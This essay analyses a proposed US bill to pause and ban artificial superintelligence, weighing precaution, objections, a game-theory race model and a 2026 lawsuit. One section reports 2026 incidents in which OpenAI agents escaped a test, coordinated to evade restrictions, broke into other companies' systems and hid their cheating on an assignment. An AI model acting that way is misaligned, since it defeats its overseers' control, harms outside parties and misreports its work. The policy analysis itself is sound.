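The pause gives the government time to hire people who can examine advanced AI before companies build more of it. This argument from option value does not require anyone to expect a catastrophe. Even Winter and Bullock, who oppose a ban, want governments to build this capacity quickly.

The condition for ending the pause is a weak point because it depends on what the department does rather than on whether the danger has fallen. An administration that disliked the law could end the pause within a few months by writing lax rules. It could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, even if researchers had found good evidence of safety. Congress could reduce both problems by setting a deadline for the rules and a minimum safety standard for them.

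Option value alone cannot justify the permanent ban, because waiting is valuable only if people can act on what they learn. Supporters therefore need to argue either that no evidence of safety will ever be good enough, or that nobody should build superintelligence even if it is safe. Sanders comes closest to the second argument when he says that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. But his objection is to who would control the technology, and public control might answer it without a ban.

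Unlike a conditional prohibition, this ban would continue until Congress repealed it, however strong the evidence of safety. Repeal would require a vote of both houses and either the president's signature or a veto override. Supporters may prefer this because companies could not end the ban by announcing too early that they had solved the safety problem.

Sanders and Casar often describe the bill as a ban on AI that people can't control, but it bans more than that. In a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, Sanders says he wants to stop "the creation of systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban systems "too powerful to control". A permanent ban on uncontrollable AI would be fairly easy to defend, because it would stop applying to a system once people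 knew how to control it. But the bill defines superintelligence by what it can do, so it would also ban a perfectly obedient system that beat people at most tasks.

Some of the arguments for the bill support only a conditional ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of current development, endorsed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The sponsors also say they are holding companies to their own promises, but those promises were conditional. OpenAI and Meta said they would halt development of systems they could not make safe, and Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that would apply "until we have better control on the situation". He thought it might win Republican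 support.

### What the incidents of 2026 establish

The sponsors cite recent events as well as forecasts. They say OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and broke into other companies' systems. In the incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to discover this. Axios reports that the agents were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. The sponsors add that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, which they take as a sign that AI could help someone make biological weapons.

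Environmental lawyers distinguish precaution from prevention, which deals with known hazards. Part of the case for the bill is now about prevention, because the incidents showed that AI agents can escape from a test and attack another company. A government can therefore require better containment, monitoring and reporting without relying on a precautionary principle. Casar's complaint that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck supports such rules, since cities license and inspect food trucks instead of banning them.

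The incidents do not show that a more capable system could disempower humanity. The agents broke rules to finish a task, and people regained control of them. Predicting extinction from these incidents requires assuming that a future system would have much larger aims and that nobody could stop it, which remains a forecast.

The incidents should still affect a sceptic's estimate. A sceptic who gives each of five steps to extinction a 20 per cent chance gets a total of about one in 3,000. If the incidents persuade that person to raise the chance of dangerous goals, and the chance that testing fails to reveal them, to 60 per cent each, the total becomes 0.2³ × 0.6² = 0.00288, or about one in 350. That is nine times higher, but most of the uncertainty is still in the steps on which the incidents provide little evidence.

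Sanders also fears disasters between these extremes, such as one on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The incidents are better evidence for some of these disasters, because a group of agents that can break into a software company might also damage a power grid or a bank. A pause and an approval system would address that danger. The case for a permanent ban still depends on the claim that no approval system could ever make superintelligence safe enough.

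### Objections from Castro and the Alliance for Secure AI

Daniel Castro, now president of ITIF, called the bill "a profound mistake" in a statement that September. He argued that AI's benefits are already tangible, "while many of the most dire risks remain speculative", and that safety research should proceed alongside development. He was more cautious than in his December 2025 article, where he dismissed the case for a ban as speculation. He now accepts that advanced AI raises real questions and wants Congress to strengthen the government's work on safety.

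Castro compares the benefits of present systems with the dangers of future ones. This is a weak objection to a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave present systems in use, but a much stronger one if the bill's list of precursor traits covers those systems too. The sponsors could therefore answer much of his objection by narrowing the list.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, so he may object more to the United States acting alone than to strict limits.

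Common Dreams reports that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a much milder one, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, the kind of system involved in the 2026 incidents. Its weakness is that companies could ignore the guidelines, much as they can abandon their own promises. Casar said that relying on such voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry".

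### The race with China

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was leading China "by a lot". He was talking about power and did not discuss safety. Supporters of the bill have a harder time answering the objection that a ban in one country would still let developers elsewhere create the danger. Castro raises this objection when he says the bill would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

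This is a risk trade-off, which invented figures can illustrate. Suppose that American and Chinese developers are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and that an American system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese one 20 per cent. The overall risk is then 15 per cent. If the United States stopped, a Chinese company would be sure to finish first, and the risk would rise to 20 per cent. But Chinese developers might work more carefully without American competition. If that reduced the risk from their system to 12 per cent, the American ban would lower the overall risk from 15 to 12 per cent.

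The sponsors propose to make an international ban official American policy and to pursue it through agreements with other countries, coordination with allies and export controls. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi, who was in Washington on a state visit that week. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Congress could meet their objection by delaying the American restrictions until China accepted similar ones, but American companies could then continue for as long as China refused.

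### When stopping serves a state's own interest

Trump's argument assumes that a state gains by racing whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, written in May 2026 by seven researchers, two of them at the Future of Life Institute, tests this assumption with game theory. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. A state that pauses works more slowly but eliminates this risk from its own system. Its expected payoff is

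P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is the chance that its own system is safe and s′ is the chance that its rival's is. Each equals 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. C is the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares all the benefits to 1 if it gets none.

Racing also makes a state more likely to win, and this effect is larger when there is less technological uncertainty, written σ. The researchers derive how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these results:

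| W | σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause without needing an agreement. Between these figures, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections and treaties could decide the outcome. The researchers call these three situations preemption, safe harmony and trust. In the lower rows, pausing becomes more attractive when the loser gets some of the benefits or when nobody is sure what it takes to win.

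A fourth situation, subversion, can arise when one state is well ahead. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states raced or both paused. By the same formulas, the leader should pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4, because it would still have a 62 per cent chance of finishing first even if its rival raced. The state that is behind should pause too only if C is above about 3.6. When C is between these values, the leader pauses and the other state races. If America is as far ahead as Trump says, then in this model it has more reason to pause than it would in a close race.

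These results depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent risk. If racing carried a 1 per cent risk but gave the same speed advantage, the figures of 1.6 and 8.9 in the top row would rise to about 38 and 171. People who think the danger is small could accept the model and still want to race, unless they considered extinction hundreds of times worse than victory is good. The researchers argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing polls, open letters and new safety institutes. Much of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump's speech suggests the opposite. The researchers accept that competition still dominates, and say only that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume.

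The model supports the bill's pause better than its ban. In the model, a state that pauses is still trying to build superintelligence and may win. Under a permanent ban it would never win, and if its rival kept racing, the risk of catastrophe would remain 15 per cent. Racing would then give the state a higher payoff however large C was, because it would face the same risk with some chance of victory. This result assumes that the race stops when someone wins. If every further superintelligent system added danger, a ban in one country would remove part of the risk. The model also gives no value to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, so it cannot show whether two states should agree to a permanent ban.

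### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models without an act of Congress (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

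The nonprofits may not need a precautionary principle. One test California courts have used for unfairness weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, which is closer to Sunstein's comparison of risks. But under the state's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a fear of future extinction does not meet that requirement. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner's case against the Large Hadron Collider failed partly because Wagner could not show a credible threat of harm. The nonprofits have stronger evidence of a threat, because some leaders of the AI companies say their systems may be unsafe, whereas CERN's physicists said the collider was safe.

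An injunction would bind the companies in the case but not their Chinese competitors, so the race objection applies to the lawsuit as well as the bill. But judges can change or lift an injunction when circumstances change. If the companies later produced good evidence of safety, they could ask the court to let them resume, which they could not do under the permanent ban.
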